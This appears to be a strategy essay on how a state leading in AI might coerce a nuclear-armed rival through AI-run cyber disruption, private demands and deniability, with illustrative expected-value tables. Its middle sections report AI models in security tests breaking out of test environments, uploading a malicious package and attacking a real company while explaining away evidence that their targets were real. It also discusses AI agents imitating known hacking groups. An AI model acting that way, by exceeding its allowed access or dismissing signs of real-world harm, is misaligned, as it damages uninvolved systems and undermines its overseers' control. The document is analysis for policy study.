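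## Quiet coercion by a state that leads in AI

Under MAIM, a state would have to give up what it may consider the most valuable technology in the world. An AI leader, a state whose AI capabilities are clearly ahead of its rivals', might do better with a smaller demand. Suppose it wants a nuclear-armed rival to stop harassing a third state's merchant ships. The rival's patrol boats follow the ships, board some and delay others. The rival finds this useful, but stopping would not endanger its territory, government or nuclear forces. It could also stop without announcing anything, by keeping the boats in port more often.

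The AI leader is considering using AI to disrupt something the rival's government values, such as the computer systems of state-owned companies, until the boats stay away. This would be compellence, because the harassment is already under way. Nobody has publicly documented a state using AI this way, so any forecast has to be inferred from older cases, research on secrecy and a few events of 2026.

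### Silence, a private demand or a public threat

A state that leads in AI could damage a rival and say nothing, hoping the rival works out why. It could deny responsibility in public while privately telling the rival's government that it caused the damage, what it wants, and that the damage will stop if the rival complies. Or it could threaten the rival openly. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this choice.

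| | Chance the rival understands | Chance it then gives in | Chance of success | Chance of escalation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent act** | 30% | 30% | 9% | 2% | 0.8 |
| **Denied act, private demand** | 75% | 30% | 22.5% | 5% | 2.0 |
| **Public threat** | 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% | −4.5 |

Success is worth 20 to the AI leader, escalation is worth −50, and doing nothing is worth 0. The private demand therefore has an expected value of 0.225 × 20 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.0.

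The rival often misses a silent message, as Iran did when it blamed its own engineers for Stuxnet. It can also miss a private message if the sender is as indirect as Wang Lei was in Geneva. Everyone understands a public threat, but the rival would then have to back down publicly, so its willingness to give in is halved in the table. A public threat is also harder for the AI leader to abandon, which should make it more believable, but the table is based on the assumption that the rival's embarrassment matters more. That assumption would have to be badly wrong to change the ranking, because a public threat would need to succeed 47.5 percent of the time to match the private demand.

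The private demand is the best of the three only while it stays private. Suppose a leak before the rival decides would leave both governments where a public threat would have put them. If the probability of a leak is *p*, the private demand is worth

2.0 × (1 − *p*) − 4.5 × *p* = 2.0 − 6.5*p*.

It does worse than silence when *p* is above about 18 percent, and worse than doing nothing when *p* is above about 31 percent. The assumption about leaks is harsh, because the AI leader could still deny a leaked message, as China did. If a leak did half as much harm, the two thresholds would double to about 37 and 62 percent.

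A loss of 50 from escalation may be much too low an estimate if the rival has nuclear weapons. If one escalation in a thousand led to a nuclear war, and the AI leader counted that war as a loss of 100,000, this alone would add 100 to the average loss from escalation. Both quiet options break even at a loss of 90, and above that the AI leader should do nothing. A modest demand would make escalation less likely but would not reduce the harm from a nuclear war.

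### How much of the capability to show

An AI leader making a private demand has to persuade its rival that it can do more damage, preferably without showing the rival what to repair. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) suggests that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should consider how unique the capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it.

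One of their examples is CANOPY WING, an electronic-warfare program that the United States allegedly developed in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command, including its nuclear command. Washington did not hint at the program to Moscow, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet air-defense communications to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept them was hardly unique, and changing procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union.

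Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, conclude that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to signal a capability when others could duplicate it and the adversary may be unable to respond. An AI leader therefore has most reason to hide the capabilities that set it apart, and can more comfortably threaten with those its rivals are about to acquire. If it expects to lose an advantage within a year, it may be more willing to show it. Showing it may also speed up the loss, because a rival that learns something is possible knows where to direct its own research. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate this problem of technology spreading.

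A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, and apparently fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that a state can both conceal and reveal, although deciding how much to divulge is difficult.

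Anthropic and OpenAI, both American AI companies, took this middle course in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said which newer standards were unaffected, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

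The companies wanted to persuade people to replace vulnerable cryptography, not to coerce anyone. A foreign government could still take the statement as information about what Washington might now be able to read. The case fits Green and Long's first condition, because two companies found such weaknesses separately and warned that labs outside the United States were also doing research. It only partly fits the second, because a countermeasure exists but takes time to adopt. The companies themselves expect to finish switching in the first half of 2027.

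A coercer would have wanted the rival to be impressed and unable to switch, but the statement described both the danger and the remedy.

CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three reasons states may reveal secret capabilities during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The shipping dispute comes closest to the first, since the AI leader might avoid sending warships by revealing part of what its AI can do.

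### Whether the rival would know who did it

If only one state's AI could have carried out an attack, the rival can identify the attacker without much forensic work. That would help the silent option, which usually fails in the table because the rival does not understand it. It would also make the AI leader's denials much less plausible. But the rival has to realize it has been attacked and be confident that nobody else has caught up.

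According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. In the cases the company examined, a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that AI could also produce weapons whose origin is very difficult to trace, unlike nuclear missiles, which satellites can detect at launch. A hacking operation probably identifies a state that leads in AI only if the operation is still well beyond what widely available models can do.

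AI can also imitate other attackers. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to behave like five hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea. In ten experiments on a simulated corporate network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques the agents used also appeared in the published profile of the group they were imitating. The researchers think investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. That may be too strong, because overlap with a published profile does not show that the imitation would fool an experienced analyst. Agents assigned different identities also repeatedly settled on the same method, which was in none of the profiles, and an analyst might take that as a sign of a shared tool.

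Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to help investigators too, by letting them combine more evidence and perhaps reach a conclusion sooner. Even if an AI ran the whole attack, he writes, investigators could still examine motives, who owned the computers involved, and what the attacker's commanders said to each other.

AI companies have records of how their models are used, which other investigators lack. Anthropic linked one espionage operation to a known Russian group after finding that the hackers had used its Claude models. But Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught an earlier Chinese campaign only because it ran on the company's own platform. A state that leads in AI could use models that no foreign company hosts, so its rival would never see the records. If the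 rival's hackers relied on the leading state's commercial models, the companies hosting those models would have records of the hackers' activity.

The AI leader wants the rival to be sure who attacked and everyone else to be unsure. Better forensics could identify the attacker to both audiences, so the AI leader may lose deniability. If it hides its role by imitating other attackers' methods, the rival may be confused too. The AI leader can resolve the rival's doubt by claiming responsibility in a private demand, which becomes more necessary as imitation improves, if this reasoning is right. Better imitation also creates a new danger, because someone else could copy the AI leader's methods and continue the attacks after the rival had complied.

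### The accident excuse and the incident channel

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Another model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

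A government accused of an AI-run attack can now plausibly say that a test went wrong. The targeted government may welcome the excuse, because it would face less pressure to retaliate for an accident than for an attack.

But a rival that believes the excuse has no reason to call off its patrol boats, so the state that leads in AI would have to privately contradict the excuse it gives in public.

The excuse would also be plausible only for some attacks. In Anthropic's incidents, each model worked alone, stuck to the exercise it had been given and did not try to hide the evidence. A coordinated, well-hidden campaign against companies connected to the patrol boats would look very different, and the rival could ask to see the records of the supposed test. The AI leader would also be admitting that it did not fully control its AI. That would make any promise to stop less credible and give rivals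 another reason for the kind of sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates.

Real accidents could add to the confusion. Suppose the AI leader had quietly promised to leave the rival's companies alone, and a model then broke into one of them during a test. The rival would probably conclude that the AI leader had cheated. Anthropic's experience suggests the truth might take time to establish. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

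In September 2026, the United States and China announced a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that some have compared the channel to the Cold War red telephone, but that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. China's State Council confirmed the agreement, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

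The U.S. and Chinese governments have both shown that they will privately discuss matters they play down in public. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. That same week, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

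Either side could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. It could also use the channel to make a threat, for example by expressing regret for an incident and adding that more might occur while tension at sea continued. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Such a message would reach senior officials and they would know who sent it, which Britain's raids in Borneo failed to achieve.

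A government that had once received a threat disguised as an accident report would also have to wonder about every later report, including a genuine one that required a quick response. The AI leader would do less harm by sending its demand through an ordinary diplomat, as Washington did with Seaborn in 1964, and keeping the accident-reporting channel for real accidents.

### Promising to leave

The AI leader can check whether the rival is complying by counting how often patrol boats stop merchant ships, but the rival has no comparable way to check that the AI leader has left the rival's networks.

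Even if the targeted state finds an intruder, it may have trouble telling sabotage from ordinary spying, and Lohn notes that the attacker may not have decided between them. He suggests that investigators who captured an AI agent might be able to question it about its purpose. Its answers would reveal little about the future if the agent's operators could quickly give it new instructions.

AI may also reduce the value of a genuine withdrawal. Attackers now prepare access in advance because they may need it at short notice. Lohn expects this preparation to become less necessary if AI can break in quickly and reliably. An AI leader that could return within hours would give up almost nothing by leaving, so leaving would be weak evidence of restraint.

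Suppose doubts like these halved the chance that a rival would give in to a demand it understood, from 30 to 15 percent. The private demand would then be worth −0.25 and the silent act −0.1, so the state leading in AI would do better to leave the rival alone.

The AI leader could try to avoid this by letting the rival judge results instead of access. It would suspend disruption on land for each week that the rival refrained from harassment at sea. Washington could not have proposed such an exchange to Hanoi in 1964 without admitting to its raids, but the AI leader would already have admitted responsibility in its private message.

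The AI leader could also promise to tell the rival which weakness it had used, so that the rival could repair it. This promise would be more believable because the AI leader would have to give something up, though the rival might suspect that the leader knew of other weaknesses. The small demand helps more, because the rival would lose very little by testing the offer. If the AI leader broke its word, the rival could send its patrol boats back out the next day.

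### The people who would know

The leading American AI companies are private, and they keep extensive records of what their models do. After identifying four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It notified the affected organizations and published its findings. It also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine transcripts and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

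A government would presumably keep a covert operation on separate, classified systems, but the people who built the model might still recognize its work. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global alert system for AI incidents, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. After those public calls, their companies would find it awkward to help a government disguise an attack as an accident. But the cryptography statement shows that companies can keep important discoveries quiet for a time and coordinate disclosure with officials.

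The risk of a leak grows with the number of people involved. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking before the rival decides, the overall risk is about 18 percent with 20 people, and the private demand is worth about as much as silence. With 37 people, the risk is about 31 percent, and the demand is worth about as much as doing nothing. An operation that needed engineers, lawyers, intelligence officers and diplomats could easily involve more than 37 people.

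The AI leader also has to consider that people on the other side could leak its demand. The Wall Street Journal's account of Geneva drew on a former official from the United States, the recipient of the apparent message. The rival government might even leak a demand deliberately, to embarrass the AI leader or rally its own public.

### An intruder near the nuclear forces

A nuclear-armed rival may fear that an unexplained intruder is looking for its weapons. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines. If the rival found foreign AI agents in the networks of a port or a telephone company, it might suspect preparations for a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy its nuclear forces before it could use them. If the East German accounts of CANOPY WING are right, such suspicions would not be absurd. The AI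 leader's aim may come nowhere near threatening the rival's vital interests, but the rival would see the intrusion before it knew the aim, and might never learn the aim if the leader stayed silent.

The quiet options lose their value if this fear raises the risk of escalation by a few percentage points. With the table's other numbers unchanged, the silent act becomes worthless if its risk rises from 2 to 3.6 percent, and the private demand becomes worthless if its risk rises from 5 to 9 percent. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that gray-zone activity using AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps.

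The leading state could privately tell its rival that the intrusion has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The rival might not believe it, since a state preparing a first strike would say the same thing. The leading state could support its claim by avoiding military networks, but it may not know which civilian systems the rival's armed forces also use.

A state that leads in AI also may not fully control where its agents go. Lohn points out that a larger number of attacks could make accidental escalation more likely even if AI made each one safer. If each intrusion had a 0.1 percent chance of causing serious unintended damage, a thousand independent intrusions would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one such accident.

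### Protecting the ships without a demand

Given these problems, a state that leads in AI might secretly disable the systems the patrol boats depend on instead of sending a message. Strategists call this denial because it denies the rival the ability to act, whether or not the attacker also denies responsibility. Like other uses of brute force, it would work without the rival's cooperation.

AI could make this more practical. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on the strategic results of cyber operations, and that AI will ease it. Suppose an operation to disable the boats would work 40 percent of the time and carry a 4 percent risk of escalation, but would achieve only half the usual gain because the rival would eventually make repairs. The operation would be worth 0.4 × 10 −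 0.04 × 50, or 2.0, the same as a private demand that never leaked. With a 20 percent chance of a leak, the private demand would be worth only 0.7. Exposure would hurt the operation too, but fewer people could expose it because the AI leader would not have to tell the rival's officials about it.

The AI leader could also create a fait accompli. It might quickly provide the third state with naval escorts and AI systems that track the patrol boats. The escorts would be visible, but nobody would have to issue a threat or publicly back down. Some of the scholars Lohn cites think states already compete in cyberspace mainly by fait accompli, taking gains that stay below the level of an armed attack.

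Disabling the boats is probably harder than the calculation suggests. In Balassone and colleagues' experiments, AI agents broke into the corporate network in all ten attempts, but on a military network, defenders held them off or fought them to a stalemate in all ten. The agents used a model from early 2026, and newer ones might do better. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that attacks run at AI speed are almost certain to alert the victim, while human guidance makes them more careful but slower. An attack on patrol boats would also look more like the start of a war than damage to a state-owned company would. And if the rival repaired the boats, the AI leader would have to attack again, risking discovery each time.

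For this aim, the escorts look like the better choice. They protect the ships directly without entering the rival's networks, though they put the AI leader's sailors close to the rival's. A private demand makes more sense when only the rival can provide what the AI leader wants. If the rival had detained a ship's crew, for example, disabling its patrol boats would not free them, and the AI leader would have to ask for their release.
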